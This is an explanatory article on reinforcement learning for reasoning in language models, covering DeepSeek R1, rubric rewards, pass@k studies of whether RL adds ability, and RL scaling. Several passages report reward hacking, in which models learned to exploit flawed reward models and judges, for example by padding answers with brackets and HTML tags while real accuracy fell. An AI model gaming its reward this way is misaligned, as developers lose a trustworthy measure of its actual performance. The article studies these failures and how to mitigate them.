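Guo and colleagues did little reinforcement learning on software engineering because the automatic tests took so long to run. Between DeepSeek-V3 and R1, the score on LiveCodeBench, a set of short programming problems, rose from 36.2% to 65.9%. The score on SWE-bench Verified, which involves fixing faults in real software projects, rose only from 42.0% to 49.2%. Programs can check both kinds of work, so the difference in gains probably has more to do with the amount of training than with whether a correct answer exists. DeepSeek also left mathematical proofs out of its training problems because it found them hard to mark, although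 a proof assistant can check a proof written in its own formal language.

The reward must also be accurate. Earlier reinforcement learning rewarded chatbots for answers that people liked. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* contrasts that subjective goal with mathematics and code, where answers can be verified. When developers can't check the answer, they often train a second model to predict what people would prefer and use its score as the reward. Training can then exploit any systematic mistake in that score, which researchers call reward hacking. Guo and colleagues saw this happen with a reward model for helpfulness, as the reward kept rising while the language model's results on programming contests fell. They therefore used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage of reinforcement learning.

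Those steps probably still helped. R1's score on ArenaHard, a test of open-ended requests, rose from 75.6% to 92.3% during that final stage, while its AIME score barely changed. However, another language model grades ArenaHard, and DeepSeek had used the same test's prompt format to collect preferences for its reward model, so some of the rise may come from training on something very close to the test. Votes by people who compared anonymous answers on the website Chatbot Arena are better evidence. In January 2025, R1 was tied with o1 for first place there, even after the site adjusted for style.

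### Rubrics and model judges

By 2026, many researchers were replacing the single overall score with a rubric, a list of specific things an answer should or should not contain. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual method. Each criterion has a weight, which is positive for desirable features and negative for undesirable ones. A language model decides whether each criterion holds. The reward is the weight of the good criteria the answer meets, plus the weight of the bad ones it avoids, divided by the total weight.

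In a hypothetical example, a model has to summarise a contract. The rubric gives 5 points for the correct notice period and 3 for saying who pays. Inventing a clause has a weight of −2, which means a summary earns 2 points if it doesn't invent one. A summary that gives the correct notice period, omits who pays and invents nothing scores (5 + 0 + 2) / 10 = 0.7. One that includes both facts but invents a clause scores (5 + 3 + 0) / 10 = 0.8.

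GRPO can use these rewards without any other change, and because they can take many values, more groups provide a training signal. But GRPO can turn small differences in reward into large differences in advantage, because it divides by the standard deviation. If seven of the eight summaries score 0.7 and the one with the invented clause scores 0.8, that one gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as a single correct answer among seven wrong ones. Training would then push hard toward summaries with an invented clause. A badly chosen weight, or one wrong decision by the judge, could cause this throughout a training run.

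Rubrics seem to work well alongside exact checks. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment that used exact checks for closed problems and rubrics for open-ended questions, and got better results than with either alone. Another project used rubrics in mathematics to penalise faulty reasoning that reached the right answer.

The results are less encouraging when the judge's opinion is the only reward. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes an experiment with school mathematics problems. The researchers knew the right answers, but they rewarded the model according to the scores of a small judge model with 1.5 billion parameters. Those scores rose sharply, while real accuracy peaked early, because the model had begun to add many brackets and HTML tags, which the judge scored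 highly. A training method that avoids solutions where small changes to the model have large effects prevented the worst of this, and it let a weaker judge match a stronger one. A penalty for moving too far from the original model also prevented the worst of it, but final accuracy was lower. A judge that small is a severe test, and developers would normally use a much better one.

Still, *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found the same pattern in tasks without checkable answers. As training went on, models scored higher with the ordinary judge that supplied their reward but began to score lower with a stronger judge, so the training reward alone would not have revealed the decline.

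Researchers are trying several ways to make judges harder to exploit. One is to use a reasoning model as the judge, which puts more computation into judging. *Open Rubric System* (2026) has the judge compare two answers directly, using criteria that it adapts to the pair, instead of scoring each answer separately. For agents that operate a computer, the judge can gather its own evidence. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026) describes ProRe, in which the judge sends an agent into the live program to check whether the task was done. This made the rewards more accurate and the trained agents more successful. WebRL keeps retraining its reward model on the agent's latest attempts, so that the training data includes the kind of behaviour the model has to score. Even with these methods, the survey lists keeping a judge reliable through a long training run as an unsolved problem.

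## Does reinforcement learning add new ability or bring out what was there?

GRPO reinforces only solutions that the model has already written. Some researchers conclude that reinforcement learning (RL) only makes existing abilities more reliable. Others think that many small steps can lead a model to solutions it would practically never have found before training, much as RL led Go programs to strategies that nobody had taught them.

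The answer affects how much developers can gain from more RL. Suppose a base model can solve 70% of a benchmark's problems if it gets enough attempts. If RL only brings out existing ability, more RL won't raise single-attempt accuracy above 70%, and developers will need a better base model or a teacher model to go further. If RL can add ability, developers can keep improving the same base model as long as they have harder problems and more compute.

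"Existing ability" needs a practical definition, because a language model gives every possible text at least a tiny probability. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that even picking tokens at random would eventually produce a correct solution. They therefore ask whether the base model finds one within a realistic number of attempts.

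### How pass@k tests the question

If a base model solves a problem in 2% of its attempts, its chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) is 1 − 0.98²⁵⁶, or 99.4%. If RL then raises the success rate to 80%, pass@1 becomes 40 times higher but pass@256 barely changes, so RL has made an existing ability more reliable. If the base model fails all 256 attempts at a problem and the trained model solves it, RL may have added a new ability. But a base model with a 0.1% success rate would also fail all 256 attempts 77% of the time, so the ability may already have been there.

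RL can raise a model's average accuracy while shrinking the range of problems it can solve. For example, a base model might solve one of a benchmark's two problems 20% of the time and the other 1% of the time. If RL raises the first rate to 90% and lowers the second to zero, pass@1 rises from 10.5% to 45%, but pass@256 falls from 96% to 50%. Researchers call pass@k at a large k the model's coverage.

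### Base models catch up

Yue and colleagues compared models before and after RL on mathematics, programming and problems that include pictures. For mathematics they used Alibaba's Qwen2.5 base models, with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. The RL-trained versions solved more problems when given one attempt at each. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the original models caught up and overtook them. On one set of quantitative problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 percentage points more within 128 attempts than its RL-trained version.

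Lucky guesses could explain this in mathematics, where flawed reasoning sometimes leads to the right number. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the correct answers to the hardest school mathematics problems. The base model reached the right answer on 25 of these problems and reasoned correctly at least once on 24 of them. The RL-trained model also reached the right answer on 25, and reasoned correctly at least once on 23. The programming results showed the same pattern, and a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

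They also compared which problems each model could solve. On the 2024 AIME, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its RL-trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. Among 50 programming problems, the RL-trained model solved only one that the base model did not.

The researchers also ran GRPO themselves on 2,000 competition problems and tested the model on 821 others:

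| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@1, other problems | Pass@256, other problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Coverage fell by about five points. But after the first 150 steps, most of the gain in pass@1 was confined to the training problems, so a run like this is weak evidence of what RL could do with far more problems.

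The table also shows that RL can still be far from a limit set by the base model. Even if 69.1% is a firm ceiling on the other problems, RL had reached only 28.3% after 450 steps. Yue and colleagues tried six RL algorithms, and each left a gap of more than 40 points.

Yue and colleagues suggest that RL on language models stays within the base model's abilities, unlike RL on Go, because there are too many possible texts to explore from scratch. Training relies on the base model's habits to produce sensible attempts, and attempts that depart far from those habits are usually nonsense and earn no reward. A distilled model had higher coverage than its base model, which fits this explanation because the teacher supplied solutions from outside the base model.

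Part of the lost coverage comes from answers becoming too similar. When the researchers made the RL-trained model's output as random as the base model's, its coverage improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. Their most direct evidence that RL reuses existing reasoning is that the base model gave high probability to the RL-trained model's answers, but they checked this on only two problems.

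### Longer training

Yue and colleagues left open whether a model given more RL would eventually overtake the base model. A team at Nvidia reported in ProRL (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) that prolonged training widens coverage. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes its results as broadly consistent with ProRL's, with large gains mostly on tasks where the base model's coverage was low.

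*Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025), another Nvidia report whose contributors include all of ProRL's authors, explains how to keep a long run going. The team trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 16,000 GPU-hours on 136,000 problems in mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and following instructions. In long runs, a model's answers often become so alike that GRPO has little to compare. To counter this, the team sampled answers with high randomness and applied a small penalty for moving away from a reference copy of the model. Since a fixed reference would eventually hold the model back, they periodically replaced it with the current version. When they extended the first run without replacing the reference, scores on programming contests dropped sharply.

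Average scores rose by 14.7 percentage points in mathematics, 13.9 in coding and 54.8 on logic puzzles. These scores come from single attempts, so they don't show whether coverage widened. Some of the gain on puzzles came from formatting, because the original model had put its answers in the wrong kind of marker. The trained model often made little progress on the harder puzzle categories, and the team suspected it lacked the necessary skills or knowledge. The original model had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, so it began with abilities an ordinary base model of its size would lack.

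### Wider on some tasks, narrower on others

Cheng and colleagues trained two newer models, Qwen3 with 14 billion parameters and Google's Gemma 3 with 12 billion, on 48,000 mathematics problems. Each run had 200 steps of GRPO, with 512 problems per step and 16 answers to each. The researchers then sampled 1,024 answers to every test problem. For Qwen3 they found:

| Test | Pass@1 before RL | Pass@1 after | Pass@1024 before RL | Pass@1024 after |
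|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 73.0% | 87.1% | 97.8% | 96.6% |
| AIME 2024 | 15.7% | 33.5% | 90.0% | 83.3% |
| AIME 2025 | 12.0% | 24.0% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 36.7% | 46.0% | 100.0% | 97.5% |
| CodeContests (programming) | 19.7% | 25.8% | 63.1% | 63.7% |
| BoxNet (planning) | 3.8% | 9.9% | 34.0% | 51.0% |

Pass@1 rose on every test, but coverage fell on three and rose on three. Several of these changes mean little. Each AIME has only 30 problems, and each change in coverage comes from two of them, mostly problems with only one to three correct answers out of 1,024. GPQA Diamond has four choices per question, so random guessing would reach 99% coverage in 16 attempts. Coverage on MATH-500 fell by six problems out of 500. Gemma's coverage also fell on all three mathematics tests, by one or two problems each. The evidence points fairly consistently to narrower coverage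 in mathematics, but the effect is small.

BoxNet, a task in which a model plans how to move coloured boxes to their targets, gives stronger evidence of wider coverage. Neither Qwen3 nor Gemma had trained on it. Qwen3's coverage rose from 34 to 51 problems out of 100, and to 67 when the researchers added 5,000 coding problems to its training. Gemma's rose from 16 to 30, even though its pass@1 fell from 9.1% to 7.3%. On one puzzle with three boxes, Gemma failed all 1,024 attempts before RL and succeeded in 749 afterward. Format doesn't seem to explain the change. In one pair of answers the researchers compared, both were correctly formatted, but the plan from before RL delivered only one of the boxes.

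RL can also make a model lose an ability. Before RL, Qwen3 solved one programming problem in 375 of 1,024 attempts, and at least one of its solutions ran quickly because it sorted the numbers first. After RL on mathematics and code, all 1,024 of its programs were too slow. Across CodeContests, the trained model solved 12 problems that the original had not, but failed 22 that the original had solved, while its pass@1 rose from 19.7% to 31.6%.

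Cheng and colleagues attribute both the gains and the losses to a change in how often a language model chooses each strategy. In their simplified model, a language model picks a strategy and then carries it out. RL makes strategies that worked on the training problems more common, and this preference carries over to problems the language model treats as similar.

RL can raise or lower a model's chance of solving a problem without adding a new strategy. In an invented example, only strategy C solves the problem, and it works every time. The base model chooses A 95% of the time, B 4.95% and C 0.05%, so it has a 40% chance of solving the problem at least once in 1,024 attempts. If RL eliminates A and favours B and C equally, those two keep their relative shares. C's share rises to 0.05 / (4.95 + 0.05) = 1%, and the model is almost certain to solve the problem within 1,024 attempts. If RL instead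 favours A and B and eliminates C, the model can no longer solve the problem.

To see whether real models behave this way, the researchers had another language model sort answers to 240 questions by strategy. Across 16 answers to each question, Qwen3 used an average of 3.24 strategies before RL and 2.66 after. But 12.7% of the answers after RL used a strategy absent from the 16 earlier answers to the same question. On one coding question, all 16 earlier programs compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the 16 later ones used binary search, a faster method that repeatedly halves the list.

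These strategies may not be new to the model. If the base model uses a strategy 5% of the time, a sample of 16 answers will miss it 44% of the time. The theory can't settle the matter either, because it assumes a fixed set of strategies. It shows that reweighting alone could explain wider coverage, but not that RL never creates a strategy.

The distinction may not matter much to a developer. If a base model fails a puzzle 1,024 times in a row, its success rate is probably below 0.3%. Raising that to 73%, as RL did for Gemma on the puzzle with three boxes, gives users something they could not have got from the base model at a reasonable cost.

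### Changing one token in 25

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, examined where in an answer RL makes a difference. They compared a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model with a version they had trained with GRPO. On 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, with 16 answers to each, RL raised pass@1 from 10.00% to 19.32%.

They then ran both models together and compared each model's most likely token at every position. If the two tokens matched, the base model generated the next token as usual. If they differed, the RL-trained model's token was used instead, which happened at about 4% of positions. The combined system scored 18.44%, so it recovered (18.44 − 10.00) / (19.32 − 10.00) = 90.5% of the gain.

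The first replacement was always the word "Alright", which is how the RL-trained model usually began. When the researchers made the base model start with "Alright" and write the rest on its own, pass@1 rose to 13.23%, or 35% of the gain. The 35% figure is less certain than the 90.5%, because starting with "Alright, I" gave only 11.61% and the base model's score without any help varied between about 8.2% and 10.3% across runs.

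Most of the gain came from later choices that simple rules couldn't reproduce. RL-trained models often write "Wait" before they check their work, but forcing the base model to write it at fixed points lowered pass@1 to 4.48%. About three quarters of the replacements the researchers examined in successful answers were ordinary wording changes. After the same opening, they also tried using the base model's most likely token wherever the two models disagreed, and reached 14.74%. The RL-trained model's specific choices therefore helped beyond the benefit of choosing less randomly.

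This result does not necessarily mean that RL adds little, because a small number of changed tokens can still depend on a lot of skill. A chess beginner would play much better if a grandmaster chose one move in 25, especially if the grandmaster also decided which one. The method cannot replace RL, since the program needs the RL-trained model at every position to find the disagreements. Answering questions this way also takes a lot of compute, because both models run throughout.

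The combined system also had higher coverage, solving 67.5% of the problems within 256 attempts, compared with 61.4% for the RL-trained model and 61.6% for the base model. Its lead over the RL-trained model is unlikely to be chance, though its lead over the base model could be. Gaining accuracy from RL therefore doesn't have to mean losing as much variety, and better training methods might avoid some of that loss.

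Zhang and colleagues got similar results when they replaced tokens in an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and, on easier problems, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. They tested the opening word and the rules for "Wait" only on the 4-billion-parameter model.

### Answer format

Some of the gain from RL may come from learning to format answers rather than from better reasoning. Developers ask the model to put its final answer in a particular marker so that an automatic checker can find it, and a correct answer without the marker counts as wrong. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) separated the two effects in a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model by using two scores. The strict score required a correct answer in the right marker, while the lenient score ignored the marker.

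After a short run, the strict score rose from 5.0% to 17.5%, while the lenient score rose from 27.5% to 30.8%, a change small enough to be noise. The share of answers with the right marker rose from 9.2% to 53.3%. If the model had learned only to use the marker, its strict score would have been about 0.275 × 0.533 = 14.7%, so most of the gain in the strict score came from better formatting.

Longer training also improved reasoning. After 2,000 more steps, the model used the marker 98.3% of the time, and its lenient score rose from 30.0% to 40.8%. Its strict score rose from 5.0% to 40.8%. More frequent use of the marker alone would have raised the strict score to about 29.5%, so roughly two thirds of the gain came from format and one third from solving more problems.

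The researchers found the same division inside the network. They tracked how strongly features, patterns of internal activity that go with particular kinds of text, were active during training. RL mainly strengthened features for line breaks, mathematical notation and the start of new steps, and about 86% of this change came in the first 50 training steps. Adding the strengthened features to the base model raised its strict score to 19.2%, about as high as RL raised it. Features for arithmetic were harder to transfer. In a separate test, forcing them on in the base model raised accuracy by only about 6 points, compared with about 34 from RL.

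Du and colleagues also took 29 school mathematics problems that another small model got wrong before RL and right afterward. The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts, but these were easy cases because it already succeeded in 23.5% of single attempts. Adding worked examples to the prompt gives a more informative comparison. On school mathematics, the examples raised the base model's accuracy from 39.6% to 74.8%, close to the 76.0% that RL achieved without them. On the harder MATH-500, they raised it from 36.0% to 45.2%, while RL reached 61.4%. Prompting with examples thus achieved nearly all of RL's gain on the easier problems but only slightly more than a third of it on the harder ones.

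Format effects complicate pass@k comparisons as well. Yue and colleagues gave their base models no worked examples, and those models often produced badly formatted answers. Poor format makes a base model look less capable than it is when it has one attempt, but over hundreds of attempts it will sometimes get the format right by chance. Base models may therefore catch up at large k partly because formatting errors no longer hold them back.

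### From small models to the frontier

These experiments used models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and fairly short training runs. Yue and colleagues' own 450-step run generated about 460,000 answers, and each of Cheng and colleagues' 200-step runs generated about 1.6 million. R1-Zero, published in January 2025, is a far larger model, and its training run generated more than three times as many answers as each of Cheng and colleagues' runs. Developers have since put much more compute into RL.

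Scale could push the result either way. A larger base model already solves more problems given enough attempts, so RL has more existing ability to bring out. It also gets at least one correct answer on more of the hard training problems, so it can learn from problems that give a small model no signal. With longer training, rare strategies have more time to become common, but useful ones can also disappear, as the fast sorting method did in Qwen3.

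Frontier training also includes tasks in which the model acts as an agent, running code or searching the web and using the results to try something else. It may then come across information that was never in its pre-training text. Yue and colleagues suggest this kind of training as one possible way past the base model's limits. In the experiments above, the model only wrote an answer and received a score, so they did not test this approach.

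The small models are good evidence of how RL works early in training, when it mostly makes existing solutions more common and answers tidier, but poor evidence of a ceiling on frontier models. Outsiders can't compare the best systems with their base models because leading companies don't release those base models. A developer could do it by saving copies of a model throughout a large RL run, then giving the base model and each copy thousands of attempts at problems that can't be solved by guessing, such as formal proofs. If later copies kept solving more problems that the base model had missed every time, further RL would be worth paying for even on the same base model.

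## How much further can reasoning training and longer thinking be scaled?

Developers can still improve language models with more reinforcement learning (RL) and longer thinking, but in most published experiments, each further gain of the same size requires multiplying the compute again. How long that stays worthwhile depends on whether accuracy levels off, how steeply it rises before then, and how much of the training budget RL already uses.

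### A curve with a ceiling

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, worked out how to forecast the end of a long RL run from its earlier part. They fit an S-shaped curve to the model's results:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R(C) is the pass rate, the average share of correct answers, after C units of RL compute. R₀ is the pass rate before RL. A is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches as compute grows without limit. C_mid is the midpoint, the compute at which the model has made half its total gain. B is the steepness, and a larger B means the model makes more of its gain near the midpoint.

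In an invented example, a model starts at 20% and has a ceiling of 60%, so its total gain is 40 points:

| RL compute | Share of the gain, steepness 1 | Pass rate, steepness 1 | Share of the gain, steepness 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the midpoint | 9% | 23.6% | 1% |
| The midpoint | 50% | 40.0% | 50% |
| 10 times the midpoint | 91% | 56.4% | 99% |
| 100 times the midpoint | 99% | 59.6% | 99.99% |

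With a steepness of 1, the first tenfold increase in compute beyond the midpoint adds 16 points and the next adds 3. Going from 10% to 90% of the gain takes 81 times as much compute at that steepness, but 9 times as much with a steepness of 2.

The study used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. In most experiments, the researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model on problems from a set of about 53,000 mathematics problems. They held out 1,000 of these and had the model answer each one 16 times every 100 training steps. They tested changes to the training recipe in runs of about 4,000 GPU-hours, then combined the best changes into a recipe they call ScaleRL.

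One ScaleRL training run used 100,000 GPU-hours, about as many as DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, though on newer chips. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 hours closely matched the results from the second half. For a larger model, a curve fitted to the first 16,000 hours predicted the results well up to 45,000 hours.

This is good evidence that a developer can predict a stable run two or three times further ahead, but weaker evidence about the ceiling, which the researchers had to infer from the curve. Even when they repeated the same run three times, their estimate of the ceiling varied by about two percentage points in either direction.

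Interconnects' *How to scale RL* (2025) describes these curves as most useful for comparing training recipes and less fundamental than pre-training scaling laws. It notes that the study didn't compare different sets of training problems, and that an 8-billion-parameter model can learn to solve most problems of this kind through simple fine-tuning on reasoning traces. Harder problems might give a different curve.

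### Recipes with different ceilings

The ceiling depends on the recipe. Khatri and colleagues compared ScaleRL with four published recipes, including DeepSeek's, and ScaleRL had the highest ceiling, at 61%. Changing the formula that turns rewards into parameter updates raised the ceiling, as did using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer.

Some changes that raised the ceiling also slowed early progress. When the researchers increased the maximum answer length from 14,000 to 32,000 tokens, the model did worse at first but ended up ahead. Larger batches, which use more problems for each update, had the same effect. A developer who compared training recipes only in short runs could therefore choose the wrong one.

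The larger model had a much higher ceiling and passed the 8-billion-parameter model's final result with a sixth of the smaller model's RL compute. Several popular adjustments, such as different ways of scaling the advantages, mainly changed how quickly the model approached the ceiling.

The gains from separate changes probably overlap. When Khatri and colleagues removed one component at a time from the finished recipe, the performance ceiling barely changed, even for components that had raised it when added to the original recipe. Removing them mostly affected how quickly training approached the ceiling. A run that levels off is therefore a reason to try a better recipe or a stronger base model, and doesn't prove that RL can't produce further gains.

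### Straight lines and power laws

Other researchers fit a log-linear law, in which every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points. Such a law has no ceiling, unlike the S-shaped curve, but the two look similar over the middle of the curve, which is almost straight when compute is on a logarithmic scale. With a steepness of 1, a model has made 25% of its gain at a third of the midpoint, 50% at the midpoint and 75% at three times the midpoint, so a run that stopped there would show no sign of levelling off. The model then reaches 90% at nine times the midpoint and 96% at 27 times.

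Cheng and colleagues tested both laws on the Qwen3 models they had trained for 200 steps, and the two curves were nearly identical over that range. They then continued training to step 350, close to twice the compute. The model trained only on mathematics followed the straight line more closely, while the one trained on mathematics and code levelled off. Forecasts for coding and planning were less reliable than those for mathematics.

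*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* extends the log-linear law to include pre-training. In its chess experiments, models with a lower pre-training loss scored higher after the same amount of RL, and models that had seen more pre-training data improved faster with each tenfold increase in RL compute. A 1-billion-parameter language model showed the same pattern in mathematics when pre-trained on 10 to 200 billion tokens. If this holds for much larger models, developers who keep improving the base model will also gain more from RL.

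Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, used a power law for the error rate, the share of problems the model gets wrong:

log L = −k · log C + E

L is the error rate, E is a constant, and k measures how efficiently the model learns. If k is 0.1 and the model gets half its problems wrong, using ten times as much compute would lower the error rate to about 40%. Lowering it to 25% would take about 1,000 times the original compute.

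The researchers trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that k rose with size according to k = K_max / (1 + N₀/N), where N is the number of parameters and K_max and N₀ are constants. A model with N₀ parameters has half the maximum efficiency, and a model ten times larger has 91% of it. Efficiency improved much more slowly above 32 billion parameters. With a small compute budget, the 32-billion-parameter model did better than the 72-billion one because it could take more training steps.

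Tan and colleagues also found that training can continue for some time without new problems. Models could practise each problem up to 25 times with no significant loss in performance, but they overfitted when they saw each one 100 times. Transfer to other subjects was a larger difficulty, as training on mathematics brought only small gains in code and science and made larger models worse at logic puzzles.

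Developers also have to decide how to divide RL compute. In *IsoCompute Playbook*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026) used about 120,000 GPU-hours to test different numbers of answers per problem, problems per step and steps. With more compute, generating more answers to each problem worked better, but only up to a point. In one set of runs, which tested up to 2,048 answers per problem, 512 remained the best choice. They argue that some limit should be expected when the base model and the set of problems stay fixed.

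The shape of the curve also depends on the measure, because a pass rate has to flatten as it nears 100%, while a rating based on wins and losses can keep rising. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained small game-playing agents that weren't language models. The agents' ratings rose by a steady amount with each tenfold increase in compute, which let the researchers forecast performance at up to 100 times more compute. But in one of the two games, the best model size did not rise steadily with compute, and the researchers doubt that every environment has a scaling law. Developers who train language models to act as agents may run into the same problem.

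### RL compared with longer thinking

Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University, argues that raising scores takes more compute with RL than with longer thinking. His October 2025 essay, *How Well Does RL Scale?*, starts from two charts that OpenAI published with o1. Both plot AIME scores against compute on a logarithmic scale, but their compute axes have no numbers. Ord estimates from the spacing that each chart covers about a hundredfold range of compute.

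In the chart for longer thinking, a hundredfold increase in compute raises the score from about 20% to about 80%, or 30 points per tenfold increase. In the chart for RL, a hundredfold increase raises it from about 33% to about 66%, or 16.5 points per tenfold increase. Ord treats the second slope as half the first, so by his estimate RL needs 10,000 times more compute to match the gain that longer thinking gets from 100 times more.

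A later OpenAI chart that includes o3 shows a similar slope: the score rose from 26% to 88% with about a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute. Ord also found that o1 needed about three times as many tokens to match o3, which had about ten times as much RL training. This fits the estimate, since the square root of 10 is about 3.2.

Ord links the poor returns to how little a model learns from each answer in RL. It may write thousands of tokens and receive a single mark of right or wrong, whereas in pre-training it gets a correction at every token. This makes RL inefficient but doesn't fully explain the shallower slope. If RL needed 10,000 times more compute than pre-training at every level of performance, its curve would be further to the right but just as steep.

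Developers accepted these returns because RL started out so small. If pre-training costs 1 unit, successive tenfold increases in RL have very different effects on the total:

| RL compute, relative to pre-training | Total training compute | Increase on the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | |
| 10% | 1.10 | 9% |
| 100% | 2.00 | 82% |
| 1,000% | 11.00 | 450% |

On a log-linear curve, each of these steps adds the same number of points. The first barely increases the size of the whole training run, while the last makes it 5.5 times larger. Ord concludes that RL can be scaled up without greatly enlarging the whole run only until it roughly matches pre-training, and that further gains from RL will depend on models using far more reasoning tokens.

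Ord (2025) attributes most of the gains on three benchmarks (82%, 63% and 92%) to longer reasoning, and the rest to better answers at the same length. Epoch AI's comparison of two Claude models, described earlier, found a more even split, so the proportions probably depend on the models and tests.

### Epoch AI's reply

Epoch AI replied in February 2026 that the cost of thinking doesn't stay high for long. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million tokens for the same score. Each token cost more, so the total cost fell only by a factor of about 3 in eight months, equivalent to about 5 in a year. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given score generally falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 a year, thanks to smaller models, shorter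 reasoning and better hardware. It adds that benchmarks may overstate the ability of small distilled models, so the true rate could be lower.

Epoch AI also considers the 10,000-fold figure unreliable. It rests on slopes read from a few points on charts with unlabelled axes, and a small difference in slope changes the result a lot. Using the unrounded slope of 16.5 points per factor of ten gives about 4,300 instead. A better training recipe could reduce the figure far more. In the comparison by Khatri and colleagues, ScaleRL had more than twice the slope of GRPO. If OpenAI doubled the slope of its RL curve, the 10,000-fold increase would shrink to 100-fold.

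Epoch AI points out that RL can enable a model to do tasks that it couldn't do before with any amount of thinking, so longer thinking can't always replace RL. But Ord and Epoch AI agree that these tasks often need long answers, so RL and longer thinking tend to increase together.

Later evidence supports parts of both arguments. The log-linear results from 2026 fit Ord's picture, in which each equal gain requires multiplying the compute. The chess experiments show that the slope changes with pre-training, so applying a figure from o1 and o3 to later models is risky. Some record-setting Claude models of 2026 came from fairly small training runs, so progress didn't depend on million-fold increases in compute. This is consistent with Ord's argument, which concerns the gains from compute alone and leaves room for better methods.

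Epoch AI's strongest point is that the cost of reaching a given capability falls over time. That doesn't make the next improvement cheap, however, and Ord's warning about RL at the frontier still applies once RL takes up a large part of the budget.

### RL's share of training compute

RL used little compute at first. Khatri and colleagues put R1-Zero's RL at 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of pre-training, far below the 20% that Epoch AI had estimated for R1 before DeepSeek published its costs. The share of arithmetic operations (FLOP) was probably even lower, because chips spend less of their time calculating during RL. If they are half as efficient as in pre-training, which is about the middle of Epoch AI's assumed ranges, RL used about 1.9% as many FLOP as pre-training.

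OpenAI used more than ten times as much RL compute for o3 as for o1, and xAI made a similar increase between Grok 3 and Grok 4. A chart xAI showed in July 2025 suggested that Grok 4's RL used as much compute as its pre-training. In October, Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were close to that point but not quite there.

According to Epoch AI, GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI prioritized post-training, where extra compute brought larger gains, but couldn't yet scale it enough to match GPT-4.5's total. In January 2026, the industry analysts Kourabi and Patel (2026) still attributed major capability gains to increases in RL compute.

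At Cursor, post-training already uses more compute than pre-training. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* reports that the company used 20 times more RL for that model than for Composer 1, starting from the same pretrained model. Scores on Cursor's own coding benchmark kept rising, with the largest gains on difficult tasks. Creeta's *Composer 2.5 hits near-frontier at 60 lower spend* and Handy AI's *Model Drop* (2026) both report that about 85% of the total compute for Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, went into Cursor's own training. That would be 5.7 times as much as went into the base model, although Cursor's share includes other training besides RL.

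These figures show that RL can remain worthwhile after it uses more compute than pre-training, but 85% may not be the best share for a developer that also pays for pre-training. Cursor could spend its whole budget on later stages because Composer 2.5 starts from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot had already trained.

The chess experiments split a single compute budget between pre-training and RL. For the smallest model tested, the best share for RL rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew. When the researchers also used their fitted law to choose the model size, the best share rose from about 20% to 28%. These shares are the best for accuracy in one attempt. With 16 attempts, the larger models gained little from RL, and more pre-training was often the better use of compute.

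Epoch AI forecast in May 2025 that RL compute would soon catch up with that of the largest training runs and then grow only as fast as they do, about fourfold a year. At that rate, another tenfold increase would take about 20 months, whereas the one from o1 to o3 took four. A 10,000-fold increase would take more than six years.

The Grok and Cursor figures fit the first part of the forecast, since RL caught up for some developers within about a year. Cursor is now training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times more total compute, which fits the second part. The leading companies don't publish enough to show whether their RL has slowed in the same way.

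### Longer thinking and more attempts

A model can use extra compute to write a longer chain of reasoning or to make several separate attempts. Ord found that a hundredfold increase in this compute often takes scores from 20% to 80%, especially on tests that need a lot of reasoning, though scores level off earlier for some combinations of model and test. The estimate mostly covers longer reasoning, so choosing the best of several attempts could raise scores further.

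Extra attempts help most when there is a way to identify the correct one. Even then, gains on real benchmarks are smaller than we would calculate by assuming independent attempts, because the model may have almost no chance on the hardest problems and repeated attempts tend to fail in the same way. Researchers still disagree about when to use one long chain of reasoning instead of several shorter ones.

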